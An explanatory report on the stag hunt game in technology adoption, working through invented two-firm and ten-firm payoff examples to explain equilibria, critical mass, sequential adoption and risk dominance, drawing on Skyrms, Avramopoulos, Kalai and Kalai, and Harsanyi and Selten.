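# The stag hunt in technology adoption: why universal defection is stable, and what decides whether a better standard emerges

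## What is a stag hunt, and when does adopting a technology become one?

In game theory, a stag hunt is a game in which each player chooses between a safe option, which gives the same payoff whatever the others do, and a joint venture, which gives everyone a higher payoff but only if enough players take part. The name comes from a story about hunters. Philosophers use the game to think about how societies form. Economists and computer scientists use it to study why people may keep using an inferior technology even though they would all gain from switching. For example, a security protocol, payment network or shared file standard is worth little to a firm if no other firm has it.

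In game theory, a game is any situation in which one player's result depends on the choices of others as well as their own. A theorist describes a game by listing the players, the strategies open to each, and each player's payoff under every combination of strategies. Payoffs are numbers, and higher is better for the player; for firms they can stand for money. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of strategies from which no player can do better by switching alone. It is strict if every player who switches alone ends up worse off. Players may dislike the equilibrium they are in, and a game may have several.

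### The hunters

The story takes up two sentences in the *Discourse on Inequality* by the eighteenth-century philosopher Rousseau. Men who set out to catch a deer understood that each had to keep his post. But if a hare ran past within reach of one of them, he went after it, and once he had it he "worried very little about making his companions lose theirs". Rousseau was describing people at a very early stage of human development, who had only a crude idea of mutual commitment and no foresight. His hunter leaves because he thinks only of the hare, not because he doubts that the others will stay.

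The modern game keeps Rousseau's animals but changes the hunters' psychology. In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004), the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that Rousseau did not specify what a hare and a share of the deer are worth, how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays, or whether two hunters might chase the same hare. Skyrms fills these gaps with assumptions. Each hunter picks deer or hare, and the chance of getting a hare does not depend on anyone else. Nobody can bring down a deer alone, the chance of success rises steeply with the number of hunters, and a deer is worth much more than a hare. In his two-hunter version, a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, a shared deer is worth 4 to each hunter, and hunting deer alone yields 0. Each hunter prefers the deer if the partner hunts deer and the hare if the partner does not, so doubt about each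 other may hold back even far-sighted hunters.

Skyrms finds the same structure in two of David Hume's examples. In one, two men row a boat, and if only one pulls, he wastes his effort. In the other, two neighbours drain a meadow they own in common. Hume thought the neighbours could manage it, since each can easily know the other's mind and sees that his own failure would end the project, but he thought it impossible for a thousand people. Technology adoption usually involves large groups.

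### Two firms, then ten

*Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (Avramopoulos, 2016) applies the game to technology adoption. The hunters are the potential adopters, the deer is the new technology, and the hare is the old one. A lone deer hunter's wasted effort corresponds to an investment that does not pay off. One example is a secure version of BGP, the protocol that networks use to route traffic across the Internet. A network that deploys it alone bears the cost and gets no extra security, but the benefit rises quickly as other networks join.

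From here on, this report uses a small example with invented numbers. Two firms exchange data, and both could move to a new protocol. Moving costs a firm C = 6, which it cannot get back, and brings it a benefit of B = 10 only if the other firm moves too. A firm that stays with the old protocol carries on as today, which counts as 0. Game theorists call moving "adopt" and staying "defect", without implying blame.

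| Payoff to a firm that… | if the other firm adopts | if the other firm defects |
|---|---|---|
| adopts | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0 − 6 = −6 |
| defects | 0 | 0 |

Both uniform outcomes are strict Nash equilibria. Under universal adoption each firm has 4 and would fall to 0 by pulling out. Under universal defection each has 0 and would fall to −6 by moving alone. Two firms that settle into universal defection have suffered a coordination failure: they are in an equilibrium that is worse for both of them than another one on offer. (A further equilibrium exists in which each firm adopts at random with probability 0.6, but theorists generally regard it as unstable and ignore it.)

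Only the ratio of cost to benefit matters for these choices. Adding 6 to every payoff and dividing by 10 changes no comparison between adopting and defecting, but joint adoption now pays 1, adopting alone pays 0 and defecting pays 0.6. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, study the two-player game in this form, with a safe payoff x between 0 and 1. For the two firms, x is C/B, or 0.6. It is also the adoption threshold, meaning that a firm does better by adopting when the probability that the other adopts is above x.

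In Skyrms's stag hunt, a hunter gets 4 from hunting stag together, 3 from hunting hare and 0 from hunting stag alone. Hunting stag is therefore the better choice only if the chance that the other hunter joins is above 0.75. In Avramopoulos's two-player illustration, each firm gains 10 if both adopt, and a lone adopter loses 1. The threshold there is 1/11, so a firm should adopt even if the chance that the other will is only one in ten. Both games are stag hunts, so a firm can infer little from the label alone about how confident it needs to be. The definition also leaves open whether defecting is the safer bet, a separate property known as risk dominance.

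Now suppose there are ten firms, and adopting brings a benefit of 10 times the share of the other nine that adopt. Adopting costs 6, so an adopter's payoff is 10 × k/9 − 6 when k others adopt. A defector still gets 0.

| Other firms adopting (of nine) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to an adopter | −6 | −2.67 | −0.44 | 0.67 | 4 |

Even when a majority of the other firms, five of nine, have adopted the technology, a firm would still lose money by joining them, but it would gain if six had adopted.

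This fits van Damme and Carlsson's general definition, in which any number of identical players choose between a safe action with a fixed payoff and a risky one whose payoff never falls as more players choose it. They prove that, ties aside, such a game has exactly two equilibria in which nobody randomises, one where everyone takes the risk and one where nobody does, and that both are strict. Avramopoulos published a very similar definition about 25 years later, believing it to be the first.

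### The prisoner's dilemma and pure coordination

A stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma, which people often use to explain why a group fails to do what would benefit all its members. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects held in separate cells gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised in 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses R for the reward when both cooperate, P for the punishment when both defect, T for the temptation payoff to a lone defector, and S for the "sucker" payoff to a lone cooperator. A prisoner's dilemma has T > R > P > S. In a stag hunt, R is greater than both T and P, and both of those are greater than S. For the two firms, R is 4, T and P are 0, and S is −6.

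The firms' problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a firm's adoption benefits the *other* firm, whether or not that other firm has adopted. Joint adoption still gives each firm 4, joint defection still gives each 0, and a lone adopter still loses 6, but a defector whose partner adopts now gets 10. Defecting is therefore the best choice whatever the partner does, and universal defection is the only equilibrium. Evolutionary theorists call this version the donation game, and it is the simplest prisoner's dilemma in *Interacting cells driving the evolution of multicellular life cycles*, a paper on how groups of cells reproduce. A factory's smoke filter has the same payoff structure, since the neighbours breathe cleaner air without having bought filters of their own.

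In the stag hunt, a firm that is sure its partner will adopt wants to adopt too, but in the donation game it wants to defect, because defecting then gives it a payoff of 10.

The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma also differ when the two firms take turns and the second can see what the first has done. In the stag hunt, once the first firm adopts, the second gets 4 by adopting and 0 by not adopting, so it adopts. The first firm can work this out, so it adopts too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second firm would get 10 by not adopting, so the first doesn't adopt. The Stanford entry concludes that the stag hunt with turns presents few issues of interest, so the two-firm example is a puzzle only if each firm must spend its money before it can see what the other has done. Taking turns helps less in large groups, because the first of several thousand networks to adopt would be betting that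 a long chain of later ones would each reason correctly and trust the rest to do so.

Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can turn it into a stag hunt. Skyrms starts with a prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 each for cooperation, 1 each for defection, 3 to a lone defector and 0 to a lone cooperator. After every round, the pair meets again with probability 0.6. One type of player always defects. The other cooperates until its partner defects and never cooperates with that partner again. On average, two conditional cooperators earn a total of 5 each. A defector who meets a conditional cooperator earns 4.5, which is 3 from the first round plus 1.5 from the mutual defection that follows, while the conditional cooperator earns 1.5. Two defectors earn 2.5 each. These total payoffs form a stag hunt. Firms that pay every year to protect one another may therefore be in a stag hunt even if any single year is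 a prisoner's dilemma. Skyrms stresses that the prospect of future rounds doesn't solve the problem of cooperation, but replaces it with a problem in which cooperation is at least an equilibrium.

Pure coordination differs from a stag hunt because it has no safe option like hunting hare. Two firms that must choose between two equally good file formats gain if they match and get nothing if they don't, so caution gives neither firm a reason to prefer one format. *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* (2024) distinguishes simple coordination from coordination dilemmas, in which everyone benefits as the better option spreads, whichever option they have chosen themselves. The classic stag hunt falls on the boundary, because a hare hunter neither gains nor loses from what the others do. Coordination dilemmas are also called "assurance games", because a cautious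 player may want assurance about the others before joining them.

### Which adoption problems qualify

By 1983, economists were treating adoption as a yes-or-no choice that affects other people. That year, in *Adoption externalities as public goods*, Dybvig and Spatt found that one equilibrium is better for everyone than all the others. Not every such choice is a stag hunt. According to Van Damme and Carlsson, paying for a public good becomes one when the group can exclude non-contributors, does not refund contributions, and provides the good only if enough people contribute.

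The same conditions apply to technology with little change. The benefit to an adopter must rise with the number of adopters, so that it is less than the cost when a firm adopts alone and more than the cost when everyone adopts. The adopter must be unable to recover the cost if the others don't adopt. The old technology must be worth the same to those who keep it, no matter how many others switch. The two firms show what happens when one of these conditions fails.

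| Version of the two-firm example | Both adopt | Lone adopter | Defector facing an adopter | Both defect | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | −6 | 0 | 0 | Stag hunt |
| Defectors receive the benefit too | 4 | −6 | 10 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| New protocol works without company | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Adopting is always best |
| Lone adopter gets a full refund | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Adopting is never worse |
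| Old protocol fails once the other firm leaves, at a loss of 6 | 4 | −6 | −6 | 0 | Coordination without a safe option |

With a full refund, a firm that adopts alone loses nothing, so universal defection remains an equilibrium only because the firm does equally well whether it adopts or not. In practice, firms can usually recover only part of what they spend, since they can resell hardware but not the weeks their staff spent on the migration. If a lone adopter could recover half of its loss of 6, the game would still be a stag hunt, but the threshold would fall from 0.6 to 3/7, or about 0.43.

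The condition on the old technology is the least strict. Avramopoulos calls it "often realistic" that the old technology neither benefits nor suffers when others adopt the new one, but a messaging service plainly gets worse as its users leave. Skyrms and the Stanford entry both still call the game a stag hunt when the hare's value depends somewhat on the other player's choice, though this dependence changes how hard it is to reach joint adoption. In the last row of the table, where a firm that stays behind does as badly as one that moves alone, a firm should adopt if it thinks the other's chance of adopting is above 0.375.

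The labels "stag hunt" and "technology adoption" are unreliable guides to a game's structure. In one widely used many-player "stag hunt", which Pacheco and colleagues introduced and *Generalized Social Dilemmas* analyses, defectors share the benefit once enough others have contributed. A player who expects enough others to contribute may therefore prefer to stay out, which nobody would do in van Damme and Carlsson's game. Results from Pacheco's version do not transfer to a payment network that gives outsiders nothing. The "technology adoption" game in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) has two investment firms competing in one market and choosing between a high and a low technology, each with its own cost and benefit. That is a different problem from whether to leave a safe old standard for a shared new one.

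Real adopters also differ from one another, unlike the ten identical firms in the running example. *Building a Sovereign Benchmark The Limits of Private Coordination* (2026) models institutions with unequal costs that decide whether to use a claim on a government, such as a bond, as their common reference. Zero adoption is always an equilibrium in this model, because a lone adopter pays the implementation cost and gets no network benefit. If the reference is useful enough, there are also two equilibria with adoption, one with a smaller network and one with a larger network. In each, the members are exactly the institutions whose costs the benefit covers. The all-or-nothing choice in the running example therefore comes partly from making the firms identical. Where costs vary widely, a technology can also settle at partial adoption.

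## Why does no firm gain by adopting alone?

Avramopoulos turns the adoption problem into a payoff rule. If S is the set of firms that adopt, firm i gets

- Bᵢ(S) − Cᵢ if it adopts,
- 0 if it defects.

Cᵢ is the firm's deployment cost, which is always positive, and Bᵢ(S) is its benefit, which grows with S. The 0 could be any other constant. In the main example, the players are the roughly 50,000 networks that make up the Internet, and each network's benefit depends on the connected cluster of adopters it belongs to.

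Universal defection is a strict Nash equilibrium. When nobody adopts, every firm gets 0. A firm that switches alone gets its benefit as sole adopter minus Cᵢ, and since a protocol that needs a partner has no benefit for a sole adopter, the firm loses Cᵢ. This holds however much the firms differ and however large the payoff from joint adoption. If joint adoption brought each of the two firms 10,000 instead of 10, a lone adopter would still lose 6. Universal defection is also a strict equilibrium for a protocol with some stand-alone value, as long as that value is below each firm's cost.

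Universal defection is a strict equilibrium only if adoption has a positive cost. If the new protocol were free, the equilibrium would be weak, meaning that a firm could leave it at no loss, as it can when a lone adopter gets a full refund. One firm might install the protocol out of curiosity, and the other would then gain 10 by joining. A cost of 0.01 is enough to make the equilibrium strict again, so strictness is a poor measure of how strong the trap is. But because the equilibrium is strict, theorists can't dismiss it as a technicality. Van Damme and Carlsson point out that a strict equilibrium passes all the established refinements, which are extra tests meant to weed out implausible Nash equilibria.

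### Between nobody and everybody

Van Damme and Carlsson's result that identical players have only the two uniform equilibria has a short proof. Suppose some players take the risk and others play safe. The risk-takers all get the same payoff, which must be below or above the safe one because the theorem rules out ties. If it is below, each risk-taker gains by switching to the safe action. If it is above, each safe player gains by joining the risk-takers, because the risky payoff never falls as more players choose it. Either way someone gains by switching, so the outcome is not an equilibrium.

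Van Damme and Carlsson call it straightforward to check that universal adoption and universal defection are both strict equilibria. The check is straightforward for universal adoption, but universal defection is a strict equilibrium only if a player who takes the risk alone gets less than the safe payoff, and their definition leaves this condition out. Without it, adopting could be the best choice for everyone from the start. The ten firms in the running example meet the condition, since a lone adopter gets −6.

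The same ten firms illustrate the proof. If five adopt, each adopter has four companions, gets −1.56 and wants to leave. If seven adopt, each adopter gets 0.67 and the other three firms want to join. If six adopt, each adopter has five companions and gets −0.44, so it wants to leave, but an outsider wants to join because it would have six companions and get 0.67. The group's direction then depends on whether an adopter or an outsider moves first.

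The proof fails if the players differ, because a payoff that attracts one firm may not attract the next. Avramopoulos nevertheless states the two-equilibrium result for stag hunts in general, even though his definition lets payoffs differ between players. He then uses the result, without proving it, to prove that profitable moves by single players can always lead to one of the uniform outcomes. *On incremental deployability* (Avramopoulos, 2018) repeats this step.

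An example with four firms shows that the claim is false. Let each firm's benefit from adopting be 10 times the share of the other three firms that adopt. Firms 1 and 2 have a cost of 2, and firms 3 and 4 have a cost of 8.

| Other firms adopting (of three) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to firm 1 or 2 if it adopts | −2 | 1.33 | 4.67 | 8 |
| Payoff to firm 3 or 4 if it adopts | −8 | −4.67 | −1.33 | 2 |

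This game satisfies every condition in Avramopoulos's definition. The payoff from adopting rises as others adopt, every firm prefers universal adoption to universal defection, and every lone adopter loses. If firms 1 and 2 adopt while firms 3 and 4 stay out, each adopter gets 1.33 and would fall to 0 by leaving, while each outsider gets 0 and would fall to −1.33 by joining. This partial adoption is therefore a third strict equilibrium, and it is a coordination failure because universal adoption would give the four firms 8, 8, 2 and 2.

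Part of Avramopoulos's theorem still holds. From any starting point, the market reaches an equilibrium if adopters who are losing money leave one by one, and then outsiders who would gain join one by one. Each newcomer raises the payoff of those already in, so nobody wants to leave again, and the process stops when no outsider would gain by joining. Perhaps only some firms will have adopted by then. So a technology that has stalled at half the market may be in equilibrium, and its makers can't assume that adoption will keep growing.

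Differences in cost or benefit produce this result, but differences in network position alone may not. Suppose all firms face the same cost and each firm's benefit depends only on the size of its cluster of adopters. If a cluster is large enough for its members to gain, a neighbour that joins makes it larger and gains too, so adoption spreads through the whole connected network.

### One firm at a time

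Network engineers call a technology incrementally deployable if its early adopters benefit. Avramopoulos makes the idea precise with what he calls a deployment graph. Each state in the graph is one combination of choices by all the firms. An arrow runs from one state to another if a single firm can make the change by switching and gains from it. One state is incrementally deployable against another if a path of arrows leads from the second to the first.

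The two-firm example has four points. Two arrows leave each point at which only one firm has adopted. One leads to universal defection, because the adopter can raise its payoff from −6 to 0 by quitting. The other leads to universal adoption, because the other firm can raise its payoff from 0 to 4 by joining. No arrow leaves either uniform outcome, so no path runs from universal defection to universal adoption, although getting one firm to adopt would open one. In general, the points that no arrow leaves are exactly the Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises.

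Avramopoulos also defines a looser graph, which includes moves that leave the switching firm no worse off. If the protocol is free, one firm can adopt alone at no loss, the other then gains by joining, and no path leads back to universal defection. If the protocol costs 6, or even 0.01, the first firm loses by adopting alone, so the looser graph doesn't include that move.

Firms can even adopt and drop out in a cycle. Suppose there are three firms, where firm 1 profits from adopting only if firm 3 adopts, firm 2 only if firm 1 does, and firm 3 only if firm 2 does. If firm 1 has adopted, firm 2 joins. Firm 1 then leaves because firm 3 is absent, firm 3 joins because firm 2 has adopted, and so on. Avramopoulos gives a three-player stag hunt with this kind of cycle. The cycle can end, because at some points all three firms can end up adopting.

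The arrows back to universal defection assume that an adopter can still avoid the cost by reverting. This holds if the cost is ongoing, such as extra staff, or if firms are still revising plans on paper. If an adopter has already spent the 6 and can't recover it, it gains nothing by going back. Those arrows then disappear, and a group in which three of ten firms have adopted stays there, because the other seven are unwilling to adopt and the three can't undo an investment they regret. In both cases, no firm gains by being the first to adopt.

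A technology may not spread even when each successive adopter would gain by switching to it. Avramopoulos (2012), in *Architectural innovation*, uses the example of TCP congestion control, the routine by which computers send less data when a link fills up. Two senders who both use it on a link of 100 units get 50 each. If one switches to a more aggressive protocol, it gets 90 and leaves 10 for the other. If both switch, congestion leaves each with 15. The aggressive protocol is incrementally deployable, but it has not displaced TCP, which Avramopoulos attributes to senders expecting retaliation. He concludes that incremental deployability is neither sufficient nor necessary for success. The example is evidence that it is not sufficient, but his explanation is less certain, because most users take whatever their operating system supplies and never choose a congestion protocol. He gives a better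 example of why it is not necessary in 2016, when he notes that Facebook drew users away from MySpace although it had little to offer the first people who joined.

### How many firms must move together

When no firm gains by switching alone, a natural way to measure the trap is to count how many firms must switch together for all of them to gain. For the ten firms, that number is seven, because six firms that switch together get −0.44 each, while seven get 0.67 each.

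*Beyond Dominance and Nash* (Kalai and Kalai, 2023) gives a measure of this kind for any equilibrium of any game. The critical mass of an outcome is the smallest number m such that whenever at least m players do their part in the outcome, each of them is making a best choice, whatever everyone else does. If m is 1, doing one's part is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best regardless of what the others do. If m is the total number of players, the outcome is only a Nash equilibrium. Resilience, the total number of players minus the critical mass, is the largest number of players who can abandon the outcome without giving anyone else a reason to follow.

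| Outcome for the ten firms | Critical mass | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Universal adoption | 7 | 3 |
| Universal defection | 5 | 5 |

If five firms move to the new protocol, the other five still do best to stay put. Starting from universal adoption, only three firms can quit without the rest wanting to quit too, so universal defection is the more resilient outcome by this measure. If the cost were 3 instead of 6, universal adoption would have a resilience of 6 and universal defection 2.

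Kalai and Kalai also show that a group one member short of the critical mass is enough to bring in everyone else. If six of the ten firms adopt, each of the other four gains by adopting, whatever the remaining three do. The six lose money until a seventh joins, so they have to trust that at least one of the others will work out that adopting pays.

In one of their examples, twelve passengers each choose between a private taxi for $100 and a van whose total cost the riders share. Everyone taking a taxi is an equilibrium, and so is everyone taking the van. If the van costs $180, two riders would pay $90 each, so the critical mass is 2, and one committed rider makes the van the best choice for the other eleven. If the van costs $1,000, the critical mass is 10. All twelve would still save money by sharing it, at about $83 each, but nine would have to commit before the van became the best choice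 for the other three.

Their main theorem derives this ranking from three conditions on a definition of equilibrium. The definition must treat all players and labels alike. An equilibrium must remain one when doing one's part becomes a best choice in more situations. An outcome that is an equilibrium in each of two games must also be one when chance decides which of the two is played. Apart from the two trivial definitions, under which every outcome or no outcome is an equilibrium, any definition that meets these conditions sets a maximum critical mass and counts exactly the outcomes at or below it as equilibria.

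The index has two weaknesses for the study of adoption. First, it depends only on which choice is better, not how much better, a limitation Kalai and Kalai acknowledge. Any cost between about 5.6 and 6.6 gives the ten firms the same critical mass of 7, though a lone adopter would lose a full unit more at the top of that range. Second, when players differ, the most reluctant one determines the index. In the four-firm example, universal adoption has a critical mass of 4, but firms 1 and 2 gain by adopting as a pair.

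In practice, the people who promote a technology may only need to think about the first group. Avramopoulos suggests in his 2012 paper that the players in the game can represent just a subset of the potential adopters, provided the technology becomes incrementally deployable once the whole subset has adopted. Among the ten firms, any seven would be enough.

### When firms can see each other move

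If two firms take turns deciding and can't undo their decisions, both adopt the better standard, because the first knows that the second will follow. In 1985 the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that this argument extends to any finite number of firms that know each other's preferences. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of network effects, sets out the argument's strengths and weaknesses.

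Suppose the ten firms decide in a fixed order, each seeing all the earlier choices. The tenth firm adopts if at least six others have. The ninth adopts if at least five have, because its own move makes six and the tenth will then follow. The requirement falls by one with each earlier firm, so the fourth adopts even if nobody has done so before it. Firms four to ten would then be the seven adopters the protocol needs. The first three firms can work this out and do better by joining, so all ten adopt and get 4 each. Universal defection could persist only if firms planned to refuse at a point where refusing would cost them money, and game theorists don't regard such plans as credible.

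This chain of reasoning, known as backward induction, still works if a few firms refuse by mistake. By the same arithmetic, later firms keep adopting as long as no more than three earlier ones have refused. But shared doubt can stop adoption. If the second firm suspects that the third will hold back out of doubt about the fourth, the second holds back too, and the first firm may end up alone with a loss of 6.

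Farrell and Klemperer find the argument fairly convincing for two groups of adopters but much less so for many, because people are unreliable at such long chains of reasoning. If early adoption is very costly, the first adopter shouldn't count on the argument, and it no longer holds once adopters stop counting on it.

They are more hopeful about large adopters. Suppose one company owned six of the ten firms and moved them all. Each of the other four would then gain by adopting, regardless of what the other three did, so the company would need to trust only that at least one of them recognized its own interest. A company that owned seven firms would not need to trust anybody. Markets with at least one very concentrated group of buyers or suppliers should therefore escape such traps more easily, as long as the players' interests don't conflict.

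Taking turns also assumes that someone has set the order. If firms choose their own dates, each may prefer to go second. Farrell and Saloner later compared such firms to penguins that want to dive for fish but know that the first one in is the most exposed to predators. Farrell and Klemperer describe a model by Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2005) in which each firm picks a target date, the actual date slips a little at random, and these small slips are enough to prevent adoption.

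Suppose running the new protocol costs each firm 6 a month and brings in 10 a month once both firms use it. A firm that postpones adoption by a day saves a day's share of the 6 if it would have been first, and loses a day's share of the net gain of 4 if it would have been second. Postponing therefore pays if the firm's chance of being first is above 4/(4 + 6), or 0.4. The two firms' chances of being first add up to 1, so at least one of them is always above 0.4. Whatever target dates the firms choose, one of them gains by postponing, so they never adopt, although both would gain if they did. This problem disappears if the running cost is below 5.

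Farrell and Saloner's result depends on firms knowing one another's preferences. In the same 1985 paper, they found that without this knowledge an industry can show excess inertia, meaning that it keeps the old standard although its members would gain by switching together. Suppose the two firms would still each get a benefit of 10 from joint adoption, but each knows only its own cost, and the other's is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20. If one firm adopts first, the other will follow only if its cost is below 10, which has a probability of one half. The first firm's expected benefit is therefore 5, so a firm with a cost of 6 won't go first. If both firms have costs of 6, neither adopts the new protocol, although each would be 4 better off if both did.

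The option to wait makes firms less willing to lead. Suppose there are two rounds, and either firm may adopt in the first round or wait and see what the other does. A firm that waits can still follow, so leading has to be better than waiting, not just better than doing nothing. This lowers the highest cost at which a firm will lead from 5 to about 3.8. (At that cost, leading is worth 5 − 3.8, or 1.2. Waiting is worth 6.2 times the 19 per cent chance that the other firm leads, which is also 1.2.) Firms with costs between 3.8 and 10 will follow but not lead. If both firms are in that range, neither adopts, which happens in 38 per cent of the pairs in which both firms would gain from switching.

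Farrell and Klemperer note that talk need not help firms coordinate when their preferences are private. It probably would help in this example, because a firm with a cost above 10 gains nothing by pretending that it would follow. A firm that profits from a competitor's wasted investment would have a reason to pretend.

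## When is defecting the safer choice?

Two firms that know each other's costs exactly may still fail to adopt a better standard together, because neither knows what the other will decide. Game theorists call this strategic uncertainty. With two firms, critical mass is 2 for both universal adoption and universal defection, so it can't be used to measure the effect of this uncertainty. A better measure is how sure a firm must be that the other will adopt before adopting becomes the better choice.

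### The adoption threshold

The adoption threshold of C/B comes from comparing expected payoffs. A firm that thinks the other will adopt with probability p expects pB − C from adopting and 0 from defecting, so adopting is better when p is above C/B. In the running example, where the threshold is 0.6, a firm expects to gain 1 by adopting if it puts the other's chance of adopting at 0.7, but to lose 1 if it puts that chance at 0.5.

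A second formula covers every two-player, two-choice game in which both uniform outcomes are strict equilibria. Van Damme's survey *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002) uses deviation losses, meaning what a player loses by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. In the running example, a firm loses 4 by leaving joint adoption and 6 by leaving joint defection. The threshold is the second loss divided by the sum of the two, 6/(4 + 6), which is again 0.6.

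The threshold in the formula depends on both a lone adopter's loss and the loss from leaving joint adoption. In the variant where the old protocol fails once the other firm leaves, a lone adopter still loses 6, but a firm that leaves joint adoption now falls from 4 to −6, a loss of 10. The threshold is therefore only 0.375.

### Risk dominance

In their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a way to compare the riskiness of two equilibria. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. In the running example, a firm that adopts gets 4 half the time and −6 half the time, which averages −1. Defecting gives it 0, so universal defection is risk-dominant. The same holds whenever the threshold,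 C/B, is above one half. Adoption would become risk-dominant if the cost fell from 6 to below 5, or if the benefit rose from 10 to above 12.

Harsanyi and Selten originally defined the risk-dominant equilibrium as the one with the larger product of the two players' deviation losses. The product is 4 × 4 = 16 for universal adoption and 6 × 6 = 36 for universal defection. The rule comes from John Nash's work on bargaining in the early 1950s, and Harsanyi and Selten wanted their theory to reproduce Nash's result.

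For identical firms, multiplying the losses adds nothing, because comparing 36 with 16 gives the same result as comparing 6 with 4. It matters when the firms differ. Suppose moving costs 2 for firm 1 and 7 for firm 2, and joint adoption still brings each a benefit of 10. Their thresholds are 0.2 and 0.7. The product of the losses is 8 × 3 = 24 for adoption and 2 × 7 = 14 for defection, so adoption is risk-dominant, even though firm 2 would not adopt if it thought firm 1 had an even chance of adopting. Van Damme shows that the product test always gives the same result as adding the two thresholds, with adoption risk-dominant if they sum to less than 1.

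Harsanyi and Selten described reasoning that leads the firms to the risk-dominant equilibrium. Each firm starts by assuming that the other already knows which equilibrium they will play, and assigns some probability to that equilibrium being adoption. Firm 1 will adopt if its probability is above 0.2. Firm 2 can't see firm 1's probability and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so it expects firm 1 to adopt with probability 0.8. This is above firm 2's threshold of 0.7, so it adopts. By the same reasoning, firm 1 expects firm 2 to adopt with probability 0.3, which is above its own threshold of 0.2, so it adopts too. In the running example, each firm expects the other to adopt with probability 0.4, below the 0.6 it needs, so both defect.

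This procedure might look arbitrary, but Harsanyi and Selten also derived risk dominance for two-player, two-choice games from four conditions:

- Every game gets exactly one verdict: the first equilibrium dominates, the second does, or neither does.
- If the game is symmetric and the players have opposite favourites, neither equilibrium dominates.
- Two games get the same verdict if every belief about the other player leads to the same choices in both.
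- If one equilibrium already dominates or ties, making it more attractive to one player makes it dominate.

The proof starts from the third condition. A firm's threshold determines what it does under every belief, so by that condition the verdict can depend only on the two thresholds. In the games that the second condition covers, the thresholds sum to 1, so every pair with that sum is a tie. Raising one firm's payoff from joint adoption in a tied game lowers that firm's threshold, which brings the sum below 1, and by the fourth condition adoption then dominates.

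Van Damme and Carlsson find the conditions convincing, but anyone who wants rational players to aim for the better outcome has to reject the third. Suppose each firm's adoption costs its competitor 5 in lost sales, whatever the competitor does. Joint adoption now leaves each firm with −1, so both would be better off if they both kept the old protocol. But the 5 doesn't depend on a firm's own choice, so both thresholds are still 0.6 and every belief still leads to the same decision. Under the third condition, the verdict must therefore stay the same, although the better outcome has changed.

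### Strict equilibria that are bad bets

Universal defection can be a strict equilibrium without being risk-dominant. It is strict if a lone adopter loses anything, but whether it is risk-dominant depends on how large that loss is compared with the gain a firm would miss by staying behind.

In Avramopoulos's two-player illustration, where the threshold is only 1/11, universal defection is strict, but adoption is risk-dominant because the product of the deviation losses is 100 for adoption and 1 for defection. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) makes the same point with two stag hunts. In both, each player gets 1 if they hunt stag together and 0 if they hunt hare together, and a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag gets −1. A lone stag hunter loses 1 in the first game and 100 in the second. Hunting stag seems natural in the first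 game but much less so in the second, where a slight doubt about the partner is enough to make it a mistake.

| Game | Loss from leaving joint adoption | Loss from leaving joint defection | Adoption threshold | Risk-dominant outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 4 | 6 | 0.6 | Defection |
| Running example with a benefit of 10,000 | 9,994 | 6 | 0.0006 | Adoption |
| Joint adoption pays 10, lone adopter loses 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.09 | Adoption |
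| Skyrms's two hunters | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | Defection |
| Lone stag hunter loses 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | Adoption |
| Lone stag hunter loses 100 | 2 | 100 | 0.98 | Defection |

Universal defection is a strict equilibrium in all six games. Knowing that no firm gains by moving first isn't enough to tell whether a firm needs to be 98 per cent sure that its partner will cooperate, or less than 0.1 per cent sure, for cooperating to be worthwhile.

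### Degrees of dominance

Risk dominance is a crude label because it depends only on whether the confidence a firm needs to adopt is above or below one half. If the cost in the running example rises from 4.9 to 5.1, the risk-dominant outcome switches from adoption to defection, although a firm needs only slightly more confidence. If the cost rises from 5.1 to 9.9, defection remains risk-dominant, but a firm now needs to be 99 per cent sure instead of 51 per cent.

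A graded version, p-dominance, avoids this. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's strategy in it is the best choice whenever that player thinks there is at least a probability p that the others will play theirs. In the running example, universal adoption is 0.6-dominant and universal defection is 0.4-dominant. The smaller p is, the more doubt about the others' choices the equilibrium can withstand. An equilibrium in dominant strategies is 0-dominant, since no belief would change anyone's choice, and every Nash equilibrium is 1-dominant.

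Yildiz explains in the lecture slides *Global Games* that the number p in p-dominance can differ from player to player. For the firms with costs of 2 and 7, universal adoption is (0.2, 0.7)-dominant. In a two-player, two-choice game, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if it is (p₁, p₂)-dominant for some p₁ and p₂ that sum to less than 1.

Shin, Rob and Morris (1995) introduced the idea in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* because they needed a measure that works for games with more than two actions. They used it to show when players without common knowledge of the game must play one particular equilibrium.

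### Risk dominance is not risk aversion

The "risk" in risk dominance is the chance that the other player does something else. The calculation compares average payoffs, as a risk-neutral player would. Such a player is indifferent between a sure 5 and an even chance of 10 or nothing. In the running example, a firm that thinks its partner is equally likely to adopt or defect should defect even if it doesn't mind gambling, because adopting loses 1 on average.

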